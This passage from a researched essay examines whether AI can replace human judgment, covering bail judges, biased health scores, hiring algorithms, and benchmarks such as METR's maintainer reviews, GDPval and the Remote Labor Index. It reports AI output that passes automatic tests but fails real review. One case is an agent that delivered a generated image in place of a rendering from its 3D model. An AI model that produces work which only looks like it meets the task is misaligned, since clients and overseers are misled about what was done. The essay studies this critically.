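Every row ends with the AI alone, but only if the AI keeps improving while people never learn to use it better. In the model, the person also makes the final decision. An organisation could instead use her opinion as an input to a formula, as Alur and colleagues do with radiologists' readings. The formula can give her opinion weight in groups of cases where it has proved informative and give it none elsewhere. In the hospital-stay example, such a formula would produce a perfect forecast by using the opinion of a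 doctor who is less accurate than the algorithm.

The model is theoretical, but experiments have found similar problems. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and others in which AI predictions did not, on average, improve the accuracy of professional radiologists' decisions unless the radiologists also received contextual information. Amin and colleagues cite research in which improving an AI made the human-AI team perform worse because people relied on the AI too much. They also cite successes, including a large deployment in call centres. Private information therefore gives an organisation a reason to keep consulting people, but it doesn't determine who should make the final decision.

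### When the system reads more of the file

Much of what people knew in these studies was already on paper. The bail judges got most of their extra facts from the same report that contained the risk score. Some of what the advisers knew was about course credits and test results that hadn't yet reached the university's records. A system that read such documents would remove part of the human advantage.

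The bail study gives an early indication of how large that part might be. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the court's simple score with a machine-learning model that used the same inputs, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%. Better use of the same facts therefore removed only some of the human advantage. The researchers also coded many of the extra facts in the reports and used them in a model to predict the better judges' decisions. Those judges had beaten the court's algorithm by 1.5 percentage points on average, and the predictable part of their decisions explained at most 0.2 points of that. The rest may have come from details the researchers didn't code or from unusual combinations of facts. Some of it could also be chance, since the researchers had picked these judges for their good results. A language model that read the entire report might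 capture more, but the researchers didn't test one.

Schechtman and colleagues doubt that a few extra database fields would replace the advisers, because the reasons in the advisers' notes were so varied. They accept that language models could collect some of this information from students, though students may tell a trusted adviser things they wouldn't tell a chatbot. The AI agents that Trinh and colleagues tested had a similar difficulty, since they did far worse when they had to ask for missing details.

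More capable AI won't necessarily change this. In Amin and colleagues' model, an AI that improves while drawing on the same sources learns more from them, but the share of its information that duplicates the person's stays about the same. It still can't learn what only that person knows until someone gives it access to new sources, such as recordings of her conversations.

An organisation that does this can check whether its staff still know something the new system does not. Alur and colleagues point out that X in their test can be an algorithm's prediction instead of its raw inputs, so the organisation could pair cases that the new system rates as equally risky, swap the staff's decisions within each pair, and see whether errors still rise. It would need many cases before concluding that they don't. When Alur and colleagues ran their emergency-room test on only 100 pairs, swapping made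 a difference in just six, and the result was not significant at the usual 5% level, although the full sample left little doubt.

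## Whether people serve goals that the score omits

The swap test shows whether staff have information about a recorded outcome that the system lacks. Staff without extra information may still be right to depart from the system's recommendations, because they may be pursuing a goal that nobody recorded. A claims examiner with the same file as the software may pay a bereaved traveller's late claim because she gives weight to something the insurer's rules leave out. But an examiner who has misjudged the claim will also pay it, and she can easily give a good reason afterwards. Researchers have worked hardest at distinguishing unrecorded goals from mistakes in the case of bail judges.

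### Grading judges on more than one goal

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime in New York by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here means a missed court date, the outcome the algorithm learned to predict.

These are the upper ends of two ranges, because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done. For the lower ends, Kleinberg and colleagues in effect assumed the worst case, that every jailed defendant would have missed court. The algorithm would still have cut crime by 14.4% or jailing by 18.5%. Their calculation relies on the court's near-random assignment of cases to lenient and strict judges. If stricter judges had used predicted risk to choose the additional people they jail, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime by jailing 48.2% as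 many additional people.

A judge could object that she wasn't trying to minimise missed court dates. If she jails a man with a steady job and a fixed address because she expects him to attack his wife, her decision looks like a mistake in a count of missed court dates. But the algorithm also did better than the judges on rearrest, violent crime and racial disparities. That result rules out the most obvious defences of the judges' choices, though only those that involve a recorded goal. If a judge releases a man because he is the only person looking after his mother, court data on rearrests can't show whether she was right.

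### Whether any goal could justify the choices

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) shows how to test for mistakes without listing the possible goals one by one. The method checks whether a judge's decisions make sense under any preferences from a broad class, combined with any private information she might have had. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applies this method to the data Kleinberg and colleagues used.

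The method treats each judge as having a cut-off, the highest risk of a missed court date at which she would still release someone. A judge who thinks needless detention is a grave harm will have a high cut-off. She may have different cut-offs for different groups, such as a higher one for young people, but the cut-off has to be the same for everyone within a group. So within each group, the average risk must be at or below the cut-off for the people she releases and at or above it for those she detains. Private information may change which people she releases, but it doesn't affect this rule.

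In an invented example, a judge hears the cases of 200 young people charged with minor offences. Based on court records, 100 are high-risk and 100 are low-risk. She releases 60 of the high-risk defendants, and 27 of them (45%) miss court, so her cut-off for release must be at least a 45% risk of missing court.

She also detains 20 of the low-risk defendants and releases 80, of whom 8 miss court. Nobody knows what the 20 would have done, but more lenient judges release 98 of every 100 similar people, and 12 of those miss court. If the other 2 would have missed it too, the total would be 14 in 100, so 14 is the maximum. Eight of the 14 are among those she released, so at most 6 of the 20 she detained, or 30%, would have missed court. Her cut-off must therefore be no higher than 30%. It can't also be at least 45%, so she must have misjudged the risks.

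Rambachan and Ludwig ran the test on the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, each of whom heard at least 5,000. At least 20% of them failed. These judges treated defendants with high-risk and low-risk records too much alike. A statistical rule would have done at least as well as these judges across a range of views about how bad detention is compared with a missed court date.

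This share is far below the 90% of judges who did worse than an algorithm in Angelova and colleagues' study, partly because the test is so lenient. A judge who passes may be serving a worthwhile goal, or her mistakes may be too small or too well hidden for the test to detect.

Even the 20% depends on the assumption that a judge uses one cut-off within each group. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that without some such assumption, suitable preferences could explain any set of decisions. They tried versions in which the cut-off was the same for everyone, or varied by race alone, by race and age, or by race and whether the charge was a felony. None of these lets the cut-off vary with family circumstances, which the data don't record. A defendant with small children may be more likely to miss court, and detaining her may do more harm. If many of the 60 high-risk people in the example were parents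 like her, the judge may have been right to apply a higher cut-off to them, and the test would wrongly report a mistake.

Judges respond to details that the data leave out. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined the written reasons that judges in Harris County, Texas, gave for decisions the court data couldn't explain. Errors in the forms explained some of these decisions, and events in other counties explained others, as when a judge knew that the defendant had been in custody elsewhere. Other decisions depended on how serious the offence was. Two assaults can look the same in a database even if one defendant dragged his wife, dropped her so that she hit her head, and punched her again when she stood up. A judge who treats him more severely may be using these details to predict further violence, in which case they would be private information. She may instead be responding to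 the gravity of what he did, which would be an omitted payoff, though bail law may not allow her to consider it.

The test can also pass judges whose goals no court should accept. Three of the four versions let the cut-off depend on race, so a judge who is consistently harsher on Black defendants out of prejudice has preferences that explain her choices. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to the unequal impact of judges' decisions, after allowing for differences in average risk. They find evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, which means judging individuals by their group's average. To defend her choices, a judge would therefore have to show both that they follow a consistent goal and that the court should pursue that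 goal.

### A health score that predicted cost

In health care, researchers have compared a score's target directly with the goal behind it. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025), a set of MIT lecture slides, reproduces much of a 2019 study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. The study examined an algorithm that an American health system used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The system automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for enrolment. It referred others above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

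The programme was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year. It did this well, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, about $5,100 and $5,000 respectively at the median score. The developers had also left race out of the inputs.

Yet at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more chronic conditions, more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year on average. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately therefore had to underestimate their needs.

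Obermeyer and colleagues simulated removing this gap by replacing healthier white patients just above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Anyone who had tested only how well the algorithm predicted costs would have missed the problem.

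The researchers then trained three new algorithms that differed only in their target: total cost, the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Each algorithm predicted all three outcomes reasonably well. They differed most on total cost. The patients in the cost algorithm's top 3% accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the weakest alternative. A health system could therefore change the target and keep most of its ability to find expensive patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites this study among the evidence that training on the true outcome can reduce racial inequities.

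The case supports the critics' claim that a good score can hide the loss of an important goal, but it gives less support to the idea that people protect that goal. The simulation compares the algorithm with a corrected version of its own ranking, and doctors may have contributed to the original problem. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on how doctors perceive Black patients' intelligence and tolerance of pain, and a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. Changing the algorithm's target was a more direct remedy than handing the selection back to doctors, which might not have fixed the problem if their behaviour had helped to lower spending on Black patients.

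### When more data makes a biased score worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that more information can make an AI's predictions worse when there is label bias, a systematic error in how the recorded outcome measures the true one, as when arrests are used to measure crime. People who expect AI to absorb what humans know usually assume that more information can only help it.

Suppose two men in different areas were each arrested twice last year. People in both areas commit an average of six offences a year, and each man's offending next year will be halfway between his own past level and that average.

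| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Share of offences that lead to arrest | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 |
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Offences last year | 4 | 10 |
| Expected offences next year | 5 | 8 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.5 | 1.6 |

A model given only past arrests assigns both men the same risk score. When it is also given their neighbourhoods, it correctly predicts more arrests for the first man and gives him the higher score, although the second man will commit more crime. The added information therefore improves the model's predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of offences.

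Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a general condition under which leaving information out of a model improves its predictions. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded proxy, X the information the model already has and Z the new information. Suppose that among people with the same X, a higher Z goes with a higher Y′ but a lower Y, or the reverse. Then leaving Z out generally gives better predictions of Y, at least when the model's prediction is linear in Z. If the record differs from the truth only by random error, the usual advice to include more information holds.

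An organisation can calculate how Z relates to the proxy, but it usually can't observe Y. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examined 25,918 felony cases from an American county and had to simulate who went on to offend, using different assumptions about neighbourhoods and crime. Whether a risk score should include the neighbourhood therefore depends partly on what its builders believe about policing. Somebody who knows how the police work in that county could give valuable advice once, when the builders choose the inputs, without deciding individual cases.

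### Describing a case and judging it

A person may also depart from a rule because she understands it differently from someone who only checks its conditions. *Judging facts, judging norms* tested this with four invented rules: an office dress code, a school meals policy, a pet code for an apartment building, and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of online workers, who didn't see the rule, said whether each feature was present in an item, and the researchers counted an item with any prohibited feature as a violation. Another group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people in each group assessed every one.

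Logically, the two methods should have given the same answers. But people were less likely to find a violation when they judged the item themselves. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and less than 8 for clothing and comments. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Such differences were more common in borderline cases. They occurred on 63% of the meals for which at least 20% of the people describing the meal had disagreed with the rest.

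One possible explanation is that people who see the rule have more context. A skirt might seem short for an office but not for a party. To test this, the researchers ran a third version in which people only described the features but knew why, such as to decide whether clothes suited an office or school. Significant differences remained. In 11 of 12 comparisons, people judging violations reported fewer of the prohibited features, so their verdict and their account of the facts seem to have influenced each other.

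Models trained on the descriptions found more violations than people did in all four settings. Similarly, if an insurer asked staff to mark whether each claim was "late" or "poorly documented", and then trained software to refuse claims with either mark, the software might refuse claims that the same staff would have paid.

It is less clear that the people in the experiment were serving an unscored goal. They may have thought that a rule against large dogs was meant for clear cases and that borderline ones deserved some leniency. They may also have been reluctant to accuse anyone, even when the accusation was justified. The experiment cannot settle this because its standard is people's own verdicts, not an independent correct answer. The participants were also online workers applying invented rules, with little at stake.

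If the leniency is worth keeping, an organisation can collect verdicts instead of descriptions. *Judging facts, judging norms* reports that models trained on verdicts reproduced people's judgments much better than models trained on descriptions. The researchers suspect that developers usually rely on factual labels, which they can often get cheaply from existing datasets. Collecting new verdicts from several people per case costs more, but the organisation would need those people mainly to train and test the software.

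### What an algorithm learns from biased decisions

The evidence so far does not rule out that people who score worse still do better on goals that nobody scores. An experiment by the economist Bo Cowgill, in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, counts against this for one kind of job. A large company trained an algorithm to screen applicants for software engineering roles. The candidates the algorithm picked also did better on qualities it had not been trained to find.

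Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, sets out a model of how software can improve on the people whose decisions supply its training data. A recruiter chooses between two types of applicant for a job test. Type 1 passes with probability p₁ and Type 0 with the lower probability p₀. The recruiter values a pass at r, but she also gets a personal benefit b from choosing Type 0. Her mood and other irrelevant influences add a random amount η to the appeal of Type 1. She chooses Type 1 only if

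r × p₁ + η > r × p₀ + b

Suppose she favours graduates of famous universities, who pass the test 40% of the time, over other applicants, who pass 60% of the time. If r is 10 and b is 3, a graduate of a famous university is worth 10 × 0.4 + 3 = 7 to her, and another applicant is worth 10 × 0.6 = 6. She usually picks the graduate, but on days when η is above 1 she picks the other applicant. After 1,000 choices she might have tested 950 graduates, of whom 380 passed, and 50 others, of whom 30 passed. Software trained to predict test results can learn from those 50 that the applicants she avoids do better.

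Her inconsistency makes the correction possible. If she had always followed her preference, there would be no results for the other applicants, and the software might repeat her bias. Cowgill concludes that algorithms offer the largest gains where people are biased and inconsistent, and that data from consistent experts may be worse for training. He expects software to reduce bias more often than eliminate it.

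The same equation shows why removing bias can do harm. Cowgill treats b as prejudice, but it could equally stand for something the employer should want, such as courtesy to customers. Software that learns only to predict test results will ignore b in either case, so the firm could end up with less courteous employees without noticing.

Cowgill's experiment suggests that this loss didn't occur at the company he studied, at least on the qualities he measured. Good qualities often go together, and recruiters may judge unscored ones as poorly as scored ones. But the experiment covered only one occupation at one company. In the health programme, a score that predicted cost accurately still underestimated the needs of a large group of patients.

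### Goals left out of the instructions

The algorithms in these studies learned to predict a single recorded outcome or label. A language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, and may have learned from it that an insurer shouldn't cut costs by losing claimants' paperwork, even if nobody tells it so. If models could reliably infer missing goals from context, the difficulty of writing down every goal would matter less.

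Recent tests of something similar have been discouraging, though they concern unstated details more than unstated values. GPT-5 struggled with the shortened GDPval prompts in 2025, and the agents that Trinh and colleagues tested in 2026 struggled when they had to ask for missing details. A model might do much better with unstated values, because most people would guess that an insurer wants to treat a dying customer decently, but nobody could have guessed what Trinh and colleagues meant by a "quick" pit stop.

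An insurer could test this by telling a model only to apply the policy terms and control costs, then giving it past claims in which experienced examiners had made an exception and counting how often it made or suggested the same one. The test would also have to include similar claims in which the examiners had refused an exception, because otherwise a model that paid every claim would get a perfect score. The examiners may have been wrong, so people who hadn't seen either decision should judge the cases on which the model and the examiners disagreed.

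## What AI benchmarks miss about professional work

People who judged an insurer's disputed claims afresh would grade each decision as a whole. Developers of AI benchmarks often grade more narrowly, using a program to check each answer against a fixed rule, because this is quick, cheap and repeatable. Broader grading measures whether someone who needed the work would accept it. A few research teams have graded the same AI work both ways, and the broader grades were much lower.

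### Code that passes its tests

Software lends itself to narrow scoring because programmers already write automatic tests, which run a piece of code and check its results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used both automatic tests and human review to score an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects. These tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. In 38% of attempts, the agent's code passed every test the human developer had written for the same task. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 submissions in full and considered none of them ready to use.

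| Problem found in review | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

Code that passed the tests usually did its main job, but it had the other problems about as often as code that failed. Four submissions are too few to be sure of this.

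A draft that isn't ready can still be useful. METR estimated that a developer would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a submission that had passed, about a third of the average time for a task. The standard was also high, because both projects have hundreds of contributors and need strict rules about documentation and style. A firm that wants a script for one afternoon could ignore most of the table.

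### Code that maintainers would merge

METR's own staff did that reviewing, but four maintainers of three well-known open-source projects did it for METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Maintainers decide whether to merge pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project's code. The four reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that grades code by automatic tests. Of the 296 pull requests, 31 had failed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each pull request they reviewed.

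The maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI code that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for their inconsistency. To measure that inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose code they would merge 34% of the time gets a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points below the test scores, compared with 35 points before it, so the maintainers' strictness towards everyone accounts for about a third of the original gap. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes, but METR treated it as exact when calculating its margins of error.

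Some rejections were for quality problems, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the change broke something else or didn't solve the problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 4 Opus produced only slightly more mergeable code than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but much more of its rejected code passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was noticeably weaker. OpenAI has pointed out that tests can also be too strict, because developers write them to check one particular change. But when METR had maintainers review code that had failed the tests, they found valid solutions for only 1 of 27 tasks.

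METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. The results are therefore better evidence for keeping a human reviewer than for having people write the code. A firm would be wrong to infer from a test score of 60% that 60% of its tasks need no human involvement, but one round of comments might have been enough to fix many of the rejected changes.

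### Two tests of finished work

Most professional work has no equivalent of a software test, so researchers ask people to compare AI work with a professional's. Two benchmarks that do this produce very different results. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had experts judge unlabelled outputs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on whole freelance projects, such as an animated advertisement or the floor plan of a flat. Raters compared each result with the freelancer's own and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The team had tried detailed checklists but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

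Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared the two.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Devised by experts | Mostly real freelance projects |
| Average time a person needs | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| An AI output succeeds if | Experts prefer it or call it a tie | A client would accept it and it is at least as good as the freelancer's |
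| Best score at launch in late 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

Both benchmarks have people compare AI work with human work, so stricter grading probably doesn't explain the whole difference in results. The benchmarks differ more in the kind of work they test. Most of the Remote Labor Index involves images, sound or 3D models, which AI systems generally handle less well than text. The agents also lacked some of the tools that freelancers use, such as Photoshop, which doesn't run on the Linux systems they worked on. In the first round, they had only an hour per project.

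Project length seems to matter less. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success rates on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as projects took people longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. GDPval is therefore more relevant to a law firm, and the Remote Labor Index to an architect's office.

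APEX-Agents, a third benchmark in Brand and Burnham's comparison, also suggests that the choice of tasks matters at least as much as the breadth of the grading. An AI grader checks answers to banking, consulting and legal tasks against a fixed list of facts. Despite this narrow scoring, the best model scored only 30% in February 2026. The tasks come with folders full of irrelevant files, and the developers deliberately made the tasks harder for AI.

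The agents' early failures on the Remote Labor Index were often easy to spot without tacit knowledge. Raters found poor quality in 46% of the deliverables, missing parts in 36% and damaged or unusable files in 18%. One video ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, and one house's appearance changed from one view to the next. These results show that the agents often couldn't do the job, which is a simpler claim than the critics' argument that people add value that scores don't capture.

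Like GDPval, the Remote Labor Index leaves out work that depends on other people. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require teamwork or dealing with a client, such as tutoring. In both tests, an agent receives one set of instructions and delivers one result, with no conversation in between. Brand and Burnham expect that even agents with near-perfect scores would not fully automate these jobs, though people would do them differently, with more delegating and checking.

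The success rate here also depends on whether one counts projects or their dollar value. Manus, the best agent at launch, completed 2.5% of the projects, but they were cheaper ones, so it earned only $1,720 of the $143,991 that the freelancers had charged for all the projects, or 1.2%.

### The newest scores

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the Remote Labor Index, which it developed with the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs has since listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. According to a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking with 41.3%. If that figure is right, the best score has risen more than sixteenfold in about a year.

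Better test conditions explain part of the rise. In the July tests, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, while the median price of the freelancers' work was $200. On some projects, using AI may therefore save much less than a comparison of token prices and hourly wages suggests.

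The Center also tried to replace its human raters with an AI judge, which allows a direct comparison of cheap and careful grading on the same work. The team set the judge's strictness so that it accepted about 3% of the work of four older agents, the same share as the human raters. The judge then accepted far too much work from newer agents.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
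|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows what such a judge can miss. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking one, but it made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was crude. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to see this, and AI systems are still weak at operating such software. The judge still ranked the AI systems in nearly the right order, so it could help a firm choose between two of them, but not estimate how much of the work either would do acceptably.

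### Research that runs but doesn't answer the question

Nobody can write the tests for original research in advance, because researchers have to decide as they go along what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose two unpublished papers, so that AI agents couldn't look up the findings, and gave the agents each paper's central question. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model have changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model and further money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

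The agents did all the engineering except for one software bug that the researchers had to fix. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty computing environments. A benchmark of engineering skill would have counted this as a success, but the original authors rejected both papers, giving the first 2 points out of 6 and the second 1.

Both agents gave up good ideas too early, and neither spent half of its $3,000. The authors thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own. But the second agent tried six approaches, dropped each within 14 hours after small experiments, and spent its remaining days arguing that no such detector could exist. Its human reviewer called that a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

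More criticism would probably not have saved the papers. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults the human authors later found but listed the worst among many trivial ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, whereas a good supervisor would have told them to start again while there was still time.

Kirgis and colleagues had also asked twelve collaborators to predict the outcome. Nine of the eleven who answered one of the questions expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors, but the agents did not. Most of these specialists in AI evaluation were wrong about which part of the work a machine could take over. Managers who decide from intuition which tasks need a person may do no better.

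The experiment covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. The team released its materials so that others can check its interpretation. No human researchers worked under the same six-day limit, and the original researchers had taken months. When the team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same faults, although that agent ran out of money after about two days, while the earlier one had left money unspent.

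### From more code to more software in use

Workplace data can show what happens when people use AI and then correct its output. He and colleagues (2026) found that developers' pull requests rose to 2.09 times the earlier level, while the shares merged and later undone stayed flat. This result is more favorable to AI than METR's review. The extra code passed the projects' usual checks as often as before, perhaps because developers repaired or discarded poor drafts before submitting them. But a merge rate doesn't measure how much a change matters, and developers can double their pull requests partly by making each one smaller.

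Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% and software releases by 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At those rates, a team that used to make 100 code changes and 10 releases a year would now make 280 changes and 13 releases. A manager who counts changes would think productivity had nearly tripled, while customers would see three more releases.

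This can happen even if the additional code is good. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it, and AI may not have sped up those steps as much. Downloads are also only a proxy, since a release can help existing users without attracting new ones. Still, the difference between 180% and 30% suggests that writing code was only one of the limits on what these developers could deliver.

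### How reliable the broader grade is

Defenders of AI's measured lead can reply that a client's or reviewer's judgment is a poor standard. The maintainers turned down almost a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted. Academic reviewers are no more consistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees at a leading AI conference assessed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

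Raters for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they could recognise acceptable work. Two raters who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI work gets more complex.

Graders may also prefer what they are used to. Raters for the Remote Labor Index know which deliverable is the freelancer's and treat it as the reference, so they could mistake an unusual solution for a worse one. METR's maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code, which rules out simple prejudice against machines, but they enforced conventions that exist to help human programmers. METR thinks it is possible but somewhat unlikely that such conventions will matter less once AI systems do most of the maintenance.

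These comparisons also favor humans. Every freelance project in the index comes with a deliverable that a professional completed successfully, so the human success rate is 100% by design. Nobody measured how often another freelancer, hired at random, would have matched that work, so an AI score of 41% doesn't mean people would do the remaining 59% well.

These objections are more serious for rejections over style, and for the two research papers, where the judges had their own answer in mind. Neither noise nor habit explains a damaged file, an 8-second video or code that doesn't solve the problem.

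### Whether the gap is shrinking

Scores under broader grading are rising, but so are narrow scores. METR's review gives the best evidence for comparing the two over time, because it graded the same code both ways for models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Test scores rose by 9.6 points a year more than maintainers' scores, though METR calls this weak evidence that the gap was growing. When it counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects the gap narrowed.

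The share of test-passing AI code that reviewers would accept rose from none in METR's earlier study to about half in its later one, but the two studies differ too much for this to show progress. The human solutions in the earlier study changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later one. Reviewers in the later study also ignored missing tests, which had counted against every test-passing submission in the earlier one.

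The gap between AI scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index grew from 45 points at launch to 70 in February 2026. If the reported Remote Labor Index score of 41.3% is correct, the gap has since shrunk to at most 59 points, because GDPval scores cannot exceed 100%. With the 21.3% that Scale Labs lists for Opus 5.5, it could be as large as 79. Even a confirmed narrowing would mostly show that AI is catching up on multimedia work, since the two benchmarks cover different tasks.

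However, the Center for AI Safety's judge, which had agreed with people about older models, overrated two newer ones by a factor of two to three. So there is good evidence that AI work is becoming more acceptable to the people who would use it, but not that narrow scores have become a better guide to how much of it they would accept. METR could test this for software by asking the same maintainers to review code from models released since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

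## Whether people notice when the metric is wrong

The Center for AI Safety learned that its AI judge was too generous to newer agents only because people had graded the same projects. Critics of replacing staff often count on someone noticing faults like this, as a doctor might have noticed why a hospital's asthma patients seemed to be at low risk. But noticing a faulty metric is a separate skill, and someone who is good at catching mistakes can be poor at it.

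Suppose the insurer's rules are sound, but its software misreads a date and wrongly refuses a claim. An examiner who opens the file can see that the refusal breaks the rules, so she can catch the error using the metric alone. Now suppose the rules are at fault, as when a health system used the cost of care as a proxy for need. If the software applies them perfectly, even a careful examiner who checks its decisions against them will find nothing wrong. To see the problem, she needs a standard from outside the metric, such as what later happened to the claimants or her own understanding of what the policy was meant to cover.

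Even mathematical proofs have this weakness. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds AI benchmarks, points out that the check is reliable only if the Lean translation of the problem is correct. If the translation is wrong, the computer can approve a valid proof of the wrong statement. Epoch had an AI translate 18 of the 68 problems in one new benchmark, and warns that errors may remain.

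### What audits of benchmarks found

METR's maintainers reviewed code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI, which created that version of the benchmark, has audited the tests themselves. In 2024 it worked with software engineers to remove bad problems from the original SWE-bench. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported on the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked whatever they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. All 82 had passed the earlier review.

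Most of the faulty tests checked for something that the task description didn't mention. In one case, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", so working code that used any other name failed. In another, the tests covered three bugs but the description covered only one. Reviewers could easily miss this, since the official solution passes its own tests. The fault shows up when the tests reject a different solution that works. By running o3 many times, OpenAI got many other solutions and could send the engineers to the problems where those solutions kept failing.

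OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would track the newer test too, because it gave a clearer signal. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these by running tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 of them broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks, and 249 were judged broken. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the true share could be higher.

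Epoch's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had more expert checking than most benchmarks. When it launched, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that mathematicians had reviewed every problem and that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a corrected version in June that addressed errors in 42% of problems, repairing 135 and removing 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

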